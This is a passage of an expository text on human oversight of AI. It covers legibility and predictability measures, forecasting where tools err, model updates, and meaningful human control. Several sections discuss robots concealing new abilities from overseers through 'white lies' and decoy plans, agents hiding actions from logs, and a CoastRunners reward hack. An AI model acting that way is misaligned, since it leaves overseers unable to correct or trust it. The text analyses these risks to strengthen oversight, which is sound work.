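which is the probability that the person correctly guesses all the remaining actions, given the starting state $S$, the goal $G$ and the actions so far. The best first action may look irrational on its own, if it leaves only one sensible way to finish.

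This differs from what Dragan's team called predictability in 2013, which was how well actions match what people expect in advance. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call that match "explicability" and reserve "predictability" for how few continuations remain open after the first steps. An explicable plan can therefore be unpredictable. If there are two equally short ways around a table, an observer will find either one unsurprising but can't tell which the robot will take.

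### An observer who may be wrong about the system

These definitions were hard to combine because each gave the observer different beliefs. For legibility, the observer considered several goals and was certain that one of them was right. For explicability, she had a single model of the robot, which might be wrong, and for predictability a single model that was correct. (A model here is her picture of the robot, including its goals, its abilities and what its actions cost.)

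Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, put all three in one framework. Their observer holds several models at once, plus a special one, $\mathcal{M}^0$, which stands for "none of the above". This unknown model gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot moved at random. When the observer sees the first part of a behaviour, $\tau$, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

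$$P(\mathcal{M} \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid \mathcal{M})\,P(\mathcal{M})$$

Explicability is the total probability of the models she already had in mind:

$$\mathcal{E}(\tau) = \sum_{\mathcal{M} \neq \mathcal{M}^0} P(\mathcal{M} \mid \tau) = 1 - P(\mathcal{M}^0 \mid \tau)$$

Legibility is the same sum restricted to models that have the robot's true goal. Since it adds up only some of the terms in $\mathcal{E}$, it can never be larger, so behaviour that makes no sense to the observer can't reveal its goal to her either. Predictability is the probability she gives to what the robot in fact does next, $\tau'$:

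$$\mathcal{P}(\tau) = \sum_{\mathcal{M}} P(\tau' \mid \tau, \mathcal{M})\,P(\mathcal{M} \mid \tau)$$

(The formula in the paper weights each model by its prior probability, but the laws of probability require the updated one, because the observer has already seen $\tau$.)

### An invented example: coffee, mail or something else

Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of an office robot and a floor manager. The numbers here are invented. The manager thinks there is a 45% chance that the robot is fetching coffee, a 45% chance that it is fetching mail, and a 10% chance that it is doing something she hasn't thought of. It is in fact fetching coffee. The robot can set off in ten ways, so the unknown model gives each a probability of 0.1.

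| Opening moves | Likelihood if coffee | If mail | If unknown | Coffee afterwards | Mail afterwards | Unknown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Turn towards the coffee | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Costly detour | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.003 | 0.69 |
| One-way loop | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

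For the turn towards the coffee, the sum is

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.4}{0.45 \times 0.4 + 0.45 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.199} \approx 0.90$$

The shared corridor leads to both the coffee machine and the mail tray. A robot that takes it behaves as the manager would expect (explicability 0.98), but she cannot tell which errand it is on (legibility 0.49). Turning towards the coffee machine is both explicable and legible.

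A robot fetching coffee is a hundred times more likely to take the detour than one fetching mail. If the manager had considered only these two goals, she would now be 99% sure the robot was fetching coffee. But the detour is such a bad route to the coffee machine that "unknown" becomes the most likely explanation, at 69%.

This result depends heavily on how suspicious she was initially. If she had given "unknown" only 1% and split the rest evenly, the same detour would leave her 83% sure that the robot was fetching coffee. If the supplier has assured an overseer that the robot only handles coffee and mail, she will explain away behaviour that should worry her.

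A robot's behaviour can be predictable without revealing its goal. The loop is a one-way passage with no side exits that runs past both the coffee machine and the mail tray. Once the robot is inside, the manager can foresee every step (predictability 1), but she can't tell what it is fetching and has reason to wonder whether it is working properly. She can also know the goal without being able to predict the route. If the robot has turned towards the coffee but a table stands in the way, and both ways round it are equally short, she can only guess which one the robot will take.

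### Whether people reason like this

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) reports an online test of an earlier version of the framework. Participants saw the first part of a robot's path on a map and guessed its goal. One group saw the robot take a detour after which it could no longer reach the mail. Under the older definition, the detour should have pointed clearly to coffee, but 27 of the 30 people in this group said the robot was after neither. Of the 31 people who saw a more ordinary path to the coffee, 28 guessed correctly.

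This strongly supports including an unknown model, though the researchers had prompted people to think of one by mentioning that the robot might have other tasks and by putting a plant and a rubbish bin on the map. The study shows that people will give up the goals they have in mind when they have alternatives to consider, but not how often an overseer would do so without a hint.

Another of their experiments supports the less obvious prediction that a path becomes more surprising when the robot has passed up better ones. People rated the same kind of roundabout path 8.2 out of 10 for surprise on a map that allowed many shorter routes and 7.6 on a map that allowed fewer. With 22 participants and a p-value of 0.04, this is weak evidence.

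People probably don't weigh every plan that another agent might be following. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) argues that nobody could, and that people instead consider a few plans and tend to pick the ones that are easiest to predict. If so, an overseer may miss a good explanation of what she sees, or settle too quickly on a familiar one.

### What legible motion does for teamwork

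Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one to collect the right ingredients for. When the cups stood close together, people took a third less time to identify the target if the robot exaggerated its movement than if it reached directly. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because a direct reach already made the target clear.

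Exaggerated movement did not significantly shorten the total time per order, partly because some people who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to make sure. Twelve of the 18 people still preferred the exaggerated movement.

The participants also worked with a robot whose program only avoided collisions and did not account for the observer. Working with it was much slower, and some people read a purpose into its random swerves. One said the robot had "tricked" them. The researchers deliberately picked the least legible of several paths the program produced, so the comparison exaggerates how poorly such a robot would usually perform.

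Afterwards, people tended to rate the exaggerated movement as closer to what they would have expected than the direct one. But in an online follow-up, 16 people who pictured the reach in advance and didn't have to work out the target chose the direct movement about 70% of the time. So asking operators after the event whether a system behaved as they expected is risky, since they may say yes because it was easy to work with.

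Studying examples of a robot's motion helps people predict it, but only to a limited extent. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 25 people to pick out a robot arm's actual movement from three videos. Participants were right 62% of the time before they had studied examples of how it moved and 77% afterwards, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When the movement was less natural, accuracy could stay low even after people had seen more than twice as many examples. In another experiment, people who had got used to the robot felt more comfortable near it, and many stood closer than was safe. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer.

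### When the observer's expectations are false

Suppose a software update lets the office robot open the locked records room, and its shortest route to the coffee machine now runs through that room. The manager doesn't know about the update. If the robot is programmed to favour explicable behaviour, it will stay in the corridor, and she will still believe that locked doors keep it out.

Sreedharan and colleagues raise this objection themselves. By their measure, a behaviour is more deceptive the less probability it leads the observer to give the robot's true model. Here she gives that model none, because she does not consider that the robot might be able to open locked doors, so the behaviour is as deceptive as the measure allows. They reply that one can regard such behaviour as a white lie, since it is meant to make the interaction easier and involves no malice. They also suggest a stricter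 version, which they call a lie by omission, in which the robot chooses from its optimal plans the one closest to what the person expects.

The reply is reasonable for a colleague who only shares the corridor with the robot, but it fails for an overseer, who needs to be surprised to find out that her picture of the robot is wrong. Under the stricter version, the robot would go through the records room when that route is shorter, and she might see it. But if the two routes are equally short, the robot takes the corridor and she learns nothing. In the later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) say it is unclear whether people want AI agents to tell white lies.

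The alternative is to correct the false belief. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a planner that can do either. It looks for a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $E$ that together minimise

$$|E| + \alpha \times \big(C(\pi) - C^*\big)$$

subject to the condition that the plan looks best to the person once she has heard the corrections. $|E|$ is the number of corrections, $C(\pi)$ the cost of the plan to the robot and $C^*$ the cost of its cheapest plan. With a high $\alpha$ the robot takes the efficient route and explains it, and with a low $\alpha$ it does what the person expects and keeps quiet. A low setting makes sense for a robot in a collapsed building with a poor radio link. But neither term counts the harm of leaving a false belief in place. If walking round by the corridor costs less than sending a message, the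 manager never hears about the records room. A deployer who wants real oversight would have to add a rule that the system always reports some facts, such as a new ability to open doors.

The same methods can be used to mislead observers on purpose. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception, and Chakraborti and colleagues describe plans that keep several goals plausible or make a decoy look likelier than the real goal. Legibility is the observer's confidence in the true goal. But she can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the goal she infers is the true one, because a well-designed decoy would raise her confidence just as effectively.

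### From robots to software agents

These definitions apply to any system, with or without a physical body, that takes a series of actions in front of someone who has ideas about what it might be doing. A supervisor could watch a software agent open files, send emails and make payments, and consider whether it is settling an invoice, preparing a report or doing something she hasn't thought of. It is harder to supply the numbers that the definitions require.

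People may not expect even a robot arm to take a short path, though that is a reasonable guess. In one experiment that Dragan and Srinivasa report, a direct reach matched people's expectations better than an exaggerated one when a dot or a human moved, but not when a two-armed robot did. They then asked five people how they expected this robot to reach for a bottle, and each described a different path. One thought the robot would grasp the bottle from above, and another thought it would push against the object next to the bottle.

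Expectations about whole tasks vary even more. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If it can't move easily, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort. They also point out that the same movements can belong to quite different tasks. This is a serious problem with software, where copying a customer database might be a backup or a theft.

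Zhang and colleagues had people label each of a robot's actions with the task it seemed to serve, then trained a model on the labels. They scored a plan's explicability as the share of its actions that people could label. Chakraborti and colleagues object that people can name a purpose for an action they would not have expected. Similarly, if an overseer can think of an innocent reason for the copied database, that doesn't show that the agent was doing its job.

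The observer also has to see the actions. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an agent can remain explicable by hiding its unexpected actions. The floor manager can watch the whole route, but someone who supervises software usually sees a log or a summary, and a high score based on that record covers only the actions it includes.

Predictability is useful only while there are actions still to come, and the same is mostly true of legibility. If a software agent finishes its work before anyone looks, the supervisor can only check whether the completed record makes sense. The agent can avoid this by announcing its plan and waiting before it acts. A tool that gives a single output, such as a flag on a scan, has no later steps to foresee, so predicting its behaviour means guessing the output from the input, as people did with the model that priced New York flats.

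Finally, the definitions describe a single encounter, whereas overseers watch the same system for months. Sreedharan and colleagues cite a hypothesis that people are less surprised by odd behaviour once they have seen something similar. This may be harmless if a robot habitually keeps close to the left wall. But if a software agent opens a payroll file it doesn't need every Monday, its supervisor may regard this as normal by the tenth week, even though nobody has found out why it does so.

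## Knowing in advance when the system will be wrong

An overseer mostly needs to know where the system is likely to be wrong, because her time is limited and she has to choose which outputs to check. Being able to predict the outputs doesn't tell her this. The floor manager may foresee every turn the delivery robot takes and still not know whether it will bring the right coffee. The people who saw the simple formula for pricing flats were the best at guessing the model's prices, but they were less likely than others to correct the bad ones.

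### Two tools with the same accuracy

A hypothetical hospital is choosing between two tools that look for fractures on X-rays. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have metal implants. Each tool is right about 900 patients. One is wrong about half the patients with implants and right about everyone else. The other makes its errors at random.

| | Fails on implants | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 patients | 100 | 100 |
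| Errors among the 200 patients with implants | 100 | about 20 |
| Errors left if a doctor reads those 200 X-rays | 0 | about 80 |

The hospital can correct for the tool that fails on implants by having a doctor read the X-ray of every patient with an implant. If the doctor makes no mistakes, this rule removes all the errors and still saves 800 readings. With the random tool, the same rule removes only the 20 or so errors among those patients, and 10% of the remaining answers are still wrong. No other rule that refers the same number of patients would do better, because nothing about a patient indicates whether the tool will be wrong. A doctor would have to read all 1,000 X-rays to remove every error, which would make the tool unnecessary.

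The errors of real tools are partly predictable. *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs* gives results for 147 cases with foreign material in the image, mostly metal. Its percentages imply that the software misjudged 37 of them, including 26 false alarms, while human readers misjudged five. Referring images with metal to a human reader would therefore help. But the software also raised false alarms on more than a third of the spine X-rays without a fracture, so this rule alone would probably leave many errors.

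A referral rule also needs a feature that staff can see before anyone reads the X-ray. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* reports that an AI system for hip fractures had occasional trouble with metal implants and with telling old fractures from recent ones. A hospital could refer patients with implants, since their records should mention them, but it can't refer patients with old fractures, because the age of a fracture is part of what the doctor has to find out.

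### Measuring how predictable the errors are

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls an outcome valid if it is good by some chosen measure, such as correctness or safety, and defines predictability as how well someone can anticipate validity. Its main example compares six self-driving systems, all with an expected score of 62.5%. System A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and system B's depends on the fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can judge whether to set off. For systems C and D, the passenger has to consider both. Systems E and F follow no simple pattern, so the passenger knows little more than the average score.

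In simplified form, the paper measures a system's unpredictability as

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p}(x) - v)^2\big]$$

Here $x$ is a case, $v$ is 1 if the system gets it right and 0 if it doesn't, $\hat{p}(x)$ is a forecast of the chance that it will be right, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of forecasting methods available. $Q$ is the average squared error of the best of these forecasts. For the random X-ray tool, nobody can do better than to forecast 90% for every patient, which gives

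$$0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

For the tool that fails on implants, a forecaster can put the chance that the tool is right at 100% for patients without implants and 50% for patients with them. The mean squared error is then $0.2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.05$.

The result depends on the forecaster as well as the tool. If nobody at the hospital records implants, both tools score 0.09 and look equally random, so an error that seems random may follow a pattern that nobody has found yet. A low $Q$ alone is also not a reason to use a tool, because a tool that is always wrong is perfectly predictable.

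The paper argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. This makes sense if someone can take over the cases where the system is likely to fail. But knowing that a car fails in fog is little use to a passenger who has to travel in fog and can't drive. If the hospital has no doctor to read the implant X-rays, it should buy the more accurate tool.

### The error boundary

Most overseers rely on a rough idea, from experience, of when to trust the system, rather than on a forecasting program. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) compares this idea with the system's error boundary, a function $f(x, h(x))$ that is true when the system's output $h(x)$ is right for case $x$ and false otherwise. The overseer's mental model is a function $m(x')$ that is true when she trusts the system. She bases it on $x'$, the features she can see, which may differ from the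 ones the system uses. She accepts a wrong output when $m$ is true and $f$ is false, and rejects a right one when $m$ is false and $f$ is true.

Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an error boundary. Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button to compute the correct answer, but they earned nothing for doing so. The game assigned the answers at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

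For one player, Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that the colour didn't matter. Players generally scored higher when a single combination of features described the failures, such as red squares, than when there were two, such as red squares and small circles. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fit the description, as long as it was always right about the others. But if it also failed on 15% of the other objects, only about half of the players chose correctly in a typical round, and players barely improved.

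The game probably overstates how well people can predict when the system will be wrong, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players and all players found out immediately whether each decision was right. A radiologist may not hear about a missed fracture until weeks later, if at all.

The developer or deployer can save overseers some of this work by telling them where the system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. People who understand a fault can sometimes also avoid triggering it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which researchers planted faults in AIs that played a battle game. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had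 an odd number of marines. A player who knew this could lure the enemy out of that corner. Participants who understood the faults better got better results.

### How a more accurate version can make the team worse

An overseer's knowledge of the error boundary can go out of date as soon as the developer updates the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

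Suppose the old version's 50 errors per 1,000 patients were all about younger patients, and the doctor ignored its advice about them and judged them correctly herself. The new version's 20 errors are all about elderly patients, and she follows the wrong advice. The AI now makes 30 fewer errors, but wrong decisions have risen from none to 20.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a game of 150 rounds, with an AI system called Marvin whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. If the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, players' results improved. If it introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right, players did worse than those whose system was never updated, because they had to learn again which objects it got wrong.

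The researchers measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

In one study, researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every model more accurate at ranking cases by risk, but the new versions made errors on 24% to 60% of the cases that the old ones had got right (a compatibility score of 0.76 to 0.40). Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. Developers can reduce it by penalizing new errors during training. In these experiments, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but achieving very high compatibility reduced it more.

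A referral rule can go out of date in the same way. If an update to the X-ray tool fixes the trouble with implants but causes errors on children's bones, a hospital still following the old rule will refer patients with implants but not children.

### Guessing what a language model can do

The X-ray tool does one job, so staff have a chance to learn its faults. But people use a language model for many tasks, and they have to guess from a few answers how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses on questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not change it. They changed it more often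 after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

These guesses matter because they determine what people use a model for. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model A that can do only arithmetic, and a model B that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. B is at least as good as A on every question. But someone who sees B solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust it with easier ones, so B may make more mistakes in use than A, which that person would probably use only for arithmetic.

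Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict people's expectations, then compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. It matched them worst for a user who requires 99% confidence, and the researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence. The evidence for this is thin, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% setting. Those scores mostly reflect how confident people were about questions the model got wrong, and people were about equally overconfident for every model.

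Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that language models do better on questions people consider easy. But even the larger models with extra training to follow instructions had no range of easy questions where users could rely on them. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert argues that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues also posted dozens of hand-picked examples of similar faults in what were then newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the faults still existed, but not how common they were.

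Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results don't tell us how often current models fail on easy questions. The findings about people may hold for longer. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people lose more confidence in an AI that fails at easy tasks. They had 577 people watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

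People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Someone who expected to succeed as often as the tool had in the demonstration should have bid up to 20 cents less after five errors than after one. People therefore seem to have reacted rather weakly, though they were also betting on their own ability to write a prompt. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams did not significantly affect the bids. An overseer who reacts like this will notice that a system makes many errors, but may not use their pattern to judge how well she can predict the next one. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared the effects of different error patterns.

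### How much work a forecaster can safely clear

A program might forecast a model's errors better than people do. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, test pairs made up of a language model and an "assessor", a separate program that estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. The assessor has to do this without seeing the model's answer. If its estimate falls below a threshold, the pair rejects the question, which a deployer could then pass to a person. (A deployer can also use the model's own confidence for this.)

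Raising the threshold usually means that the model answers fewer questions but gets more of them right. Pacchiardi and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of questions rejected, and call the result an accuracy-rejection curve. From the curve they read off the "predictably valid region", which is the largest share of questions the model can answer while its error rate stays within a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$:

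$$\text{PVR}(\epsilon) = \max_t \big\{\, P(a(x) \geq t) \;:\; P(\text{wrong} \mid a(x) \geq t) \leq \epsilon \,\big\}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the assessor's estimate for question $x$ and $t$ is the threshold. Suppose the hospital accepts an error rate of 5%. If the assessor can identify patients with implants, the tool that fails on those patients has a predictably valid region of 80%, because it can handle every patient without an implant. The random tool has a predictably valid region of zero, because 10% of its answers are wrong in any group the assessor picks.

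Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple assessors for 41 language models. Most were slightly better or slightly worse than guessing, and only a few were noticeably better. The best pairs of model and assessor could answer a good share of the questions at an error tolerance of 20%, but the share fell sharply at 10% and 5%, and was close to zero at stricter levels. The share was also lower when the researchers trained the assessors on one set of questions and tested them on another. A deployer should expect the same problem if the cases change after it has set its referral rule. But these assessors used only the text of the question, and one that also used the model's internal activity might do better.

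### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The X-ray tool's random errors were scattered across patients. A language model can also be random in another way, by giving different answers when someone asks it the same question several times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, typically ran each task at least 30 times and split the model's error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

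Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, all of its error is bias, but if it picks a different option on each run, much of its error is variance. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence".

The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because among runs of the same question, those with longer reasoning were also less consistent, though about as accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest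 ones.

Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics object that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure total error. A model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 gets 99.9% of its error from variance. A model with 0.1 of each gets only 50% from variance but is far less reliable, with about 200 times the total error. Neither the share nor the total indicates how much harm a failure would do. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues stress that they measure what errors look like, not how often they occur.

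If a model's rare failures differ from run to run, it is reasonable to think the model is unlikely to pursue the same harmful goal each time. But these experiments can't rule out such a goal, because they mostly used tasks with known right answers, and a model that hid its aims during testing could do well on all of them.

The split is more useful for choosing a remedy. If an overseer runs a model several times, inconsistent errors tend to show up as disagreements between the answers. Averaging $E$ answers reduces the variance to about $1/E$ of what it was but leaves the bias unchanged. If the X-ray tool gives the same wrong answer about an implant every time, running it again won't help, and the hospital needs to know that implants are the problem. Repetition also helps little once a software agent has acted, because running the agent again doesn't reverse a payment it has already sent.

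## What it means for a decision to fit human intention

The X-ray tool's errors were easy to count because everyone agreed on the right answers, but people often disagree. When the head-scan tool flags a small, old bleed, the flag is accurate but does nothing for the urgent patients the hospital bought the tool to help.

A system fits human intention when what it does matches what the relevant people meant it to achieve, as opposed to what they literally said. To judge the flag by this standard, someone has to find out what the hospital intended and decide whether that counts for more than what the radiologist or the patient intended.

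### What a person says, means and wants

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those their behaviour shows), informed preferences (those they would have if they were rational and knew the facts) and interests. If a runner told an AI shopping assistant to order the cheapest running shoes, for example, the order could differ depending on which of these five the assistant followed.

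| What the assistant follows | Relevant fact | What it orders |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | She asked for the cheapest running shoes | A child's pair for $8 |
| Her intention | She meant shoes that she could wear | The cheapest pair in her size, for $40 |
| Her revealed preference | She has bought the same expensive brand five times in a row | That brand, for $120 |
| Her informed preference | She doesn't know that this year's version wears out in two months, and would switch if she did | A sturdier pair for $70 |
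| Her interest | She has a stress fracture and plans to race on it, although she knows the risk | Nothing |

Hardly anyone defends following instructions to the letter. Gabriel describes an AI agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent earned a high score by going in circles and never finished the race.

Following intentions avoids this mistake, but an intention can be misinformed or harmful. A system that works quickly will also reach situations that nobody had formed an intention about.

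A person's past behaviour could fill some of these gaps, but it is ambiguous evidence. The runner may have bought the $120 brand because she likes it or because the shop near her office sells nothing else. There is also little evidence of how people behave in emergencies, since most have been in few. And people adapt to what they have. Someone who has always had poor medical care may ask for very little, and a system that learned from her requests would go on giving her very little.

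The system can also change what people prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while using AI, so a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want. If the assistant shows the runner one brand first for a year and she comes to like it, her satisfaction is poor evidence that the assistant served her well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that preferences are useful evidence of a person's values and reasons but should not be the target of alignment.

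A different problem with informed preferences and interests is that somebody else has to work them out. The assistant can't observe what the runner would choose if she knew about the soles. Information also doesn't always protect people: she knows about her fracture and wants to race anyway. If the assistant followed her interest, it would refuse to sell shoes to an adult who understands the risk, and many people would reasonably object.

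Gabriel also points out that an act such as theft can be in a person's interest without being right. He therefore adds values to the list and favours principles that combine the options, such as letting people direct a system as they like unless doing so would harm others. For oversight, intention is still the most practical place to start, because an overseer can ask the runner what she meant but can't consult a better-informed version of her. Once the overseer knows the intention, the other notions give grounds for questioning it.

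### When people's intentions conflict

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to assume a single human operator, but in most hybrid decision systems more than one person's wishes matter. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that recommends when patients can go home. The managers bought it to free up beds, the doctor who uses it wants to know who can leave safely, and a patient who lives alone wants to stay until Monday. If the tool recommends discharge on Friday, it may do what the managers intended but fail the doctor and the patient. The claim that the tool "does what people intend" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whose intention is meant.

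The deployer has a case for coming first because it pays for the system, sets the rules and carries many of the legal duties, though its authority has limits. For example, hospital managers may decide how many beds to keep, but they may not send a patient home in danger. The affected person is in the weakest position because she usually gives the system no instructions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of other people.

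*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a compromise called "personalisation within bounds", in which users can adjust a system to their liking as long as they don't break certain community rules or values. This helps when people already agree on the bounds, but otherwise they will argue about who sets them. Gabriel argues that people with different moral views will never agree on one true theory to build into machines, so they should look for principles they could all accept as fair.

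In the hospital, that might mean a safety standard that managers can't loosen, a right for patients to contest a discharge, and freedom for managers to decide everything else. The hospital should write this down before it starts using the tool. Otherwise each overseer will follow her own intentions, which may be only to get through the queue.

### Meaningful human control

In the debate about autonomous weapons, campaigners and diplomats argued for a more demanding idea, that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force so that they, not computers, make the important decisions and answer for them. Many states liked the principle, but nobody had defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that any system under such control must meet, whether it is a weapon or a car.

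The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The system must be one that would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different, so good behaviour so far is not enough. For example, when an officer orders a strike on a building because it holds combatants, the system must hold fire if the people inside turn out to be children.

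A well-known image classifier shows how a system can fail this test while giving only right answers. It distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error, by detecting snow. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so the classifier would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both kinds of understanding, so if the weapon kills civilians, it may be impossible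 to fairly hold anyone responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in every decision without controlling any of them, while a failure may still trace back to a designer who left the project years ago. People therefore have duties well before anything goes wrong. A pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and the designers have to make that check possible. By this standard, putting a clinician's name on each prescription that Nolla's AI writes is not enough to establish control, because the clinician would also need to know what the AI gets wrong.

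A deployer can also meet the tracking condition by simplifying the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

### Objections to the tracking condition

The definition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and reply that the answer depends on the setting. A self-driving car should follow traffic law and some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's personal reading of them. That seems right for cars, where a public authority has already settled most of the rules. The hospital with the discharge tool has no such rules, so the theory does not resolve its managers' original dispute. They can all accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether the tool meets it.

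Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a harder case in the same paper. A commander knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They argue that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. One might object that this defeats the purpose of the definition. They reply that control is necessary for good conduct but doesn't guarantee it, and that their account is right about what matters, which is that the commander is plainly to blame.

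This reply is good for assigning blame but less helpful for judging whether a system serves the people it affects. "Reasons" can also mean either the considerations that move a person or those that ought to move her, and the commander's weapon tracks only the first kind. Designers can't build to a definition that is unclear on such points. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in current accounts so that designers can apply them.

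A further, practical objection is that tracking concerns what a system would do in situations that have not occurred, and there are endlessly many of those. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect tracking above a threshold that rises with the stakes, so a robot in a hospital should respond to signs of distress more reliably than one in a shop. Testers can then focus on the cases that matter most, for instance by showing the classifier huskies in snow. But testers can vary only the features they think of, so one who never considered the background would have approved the classifier.

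### Inferring a goal from a flawed instruction

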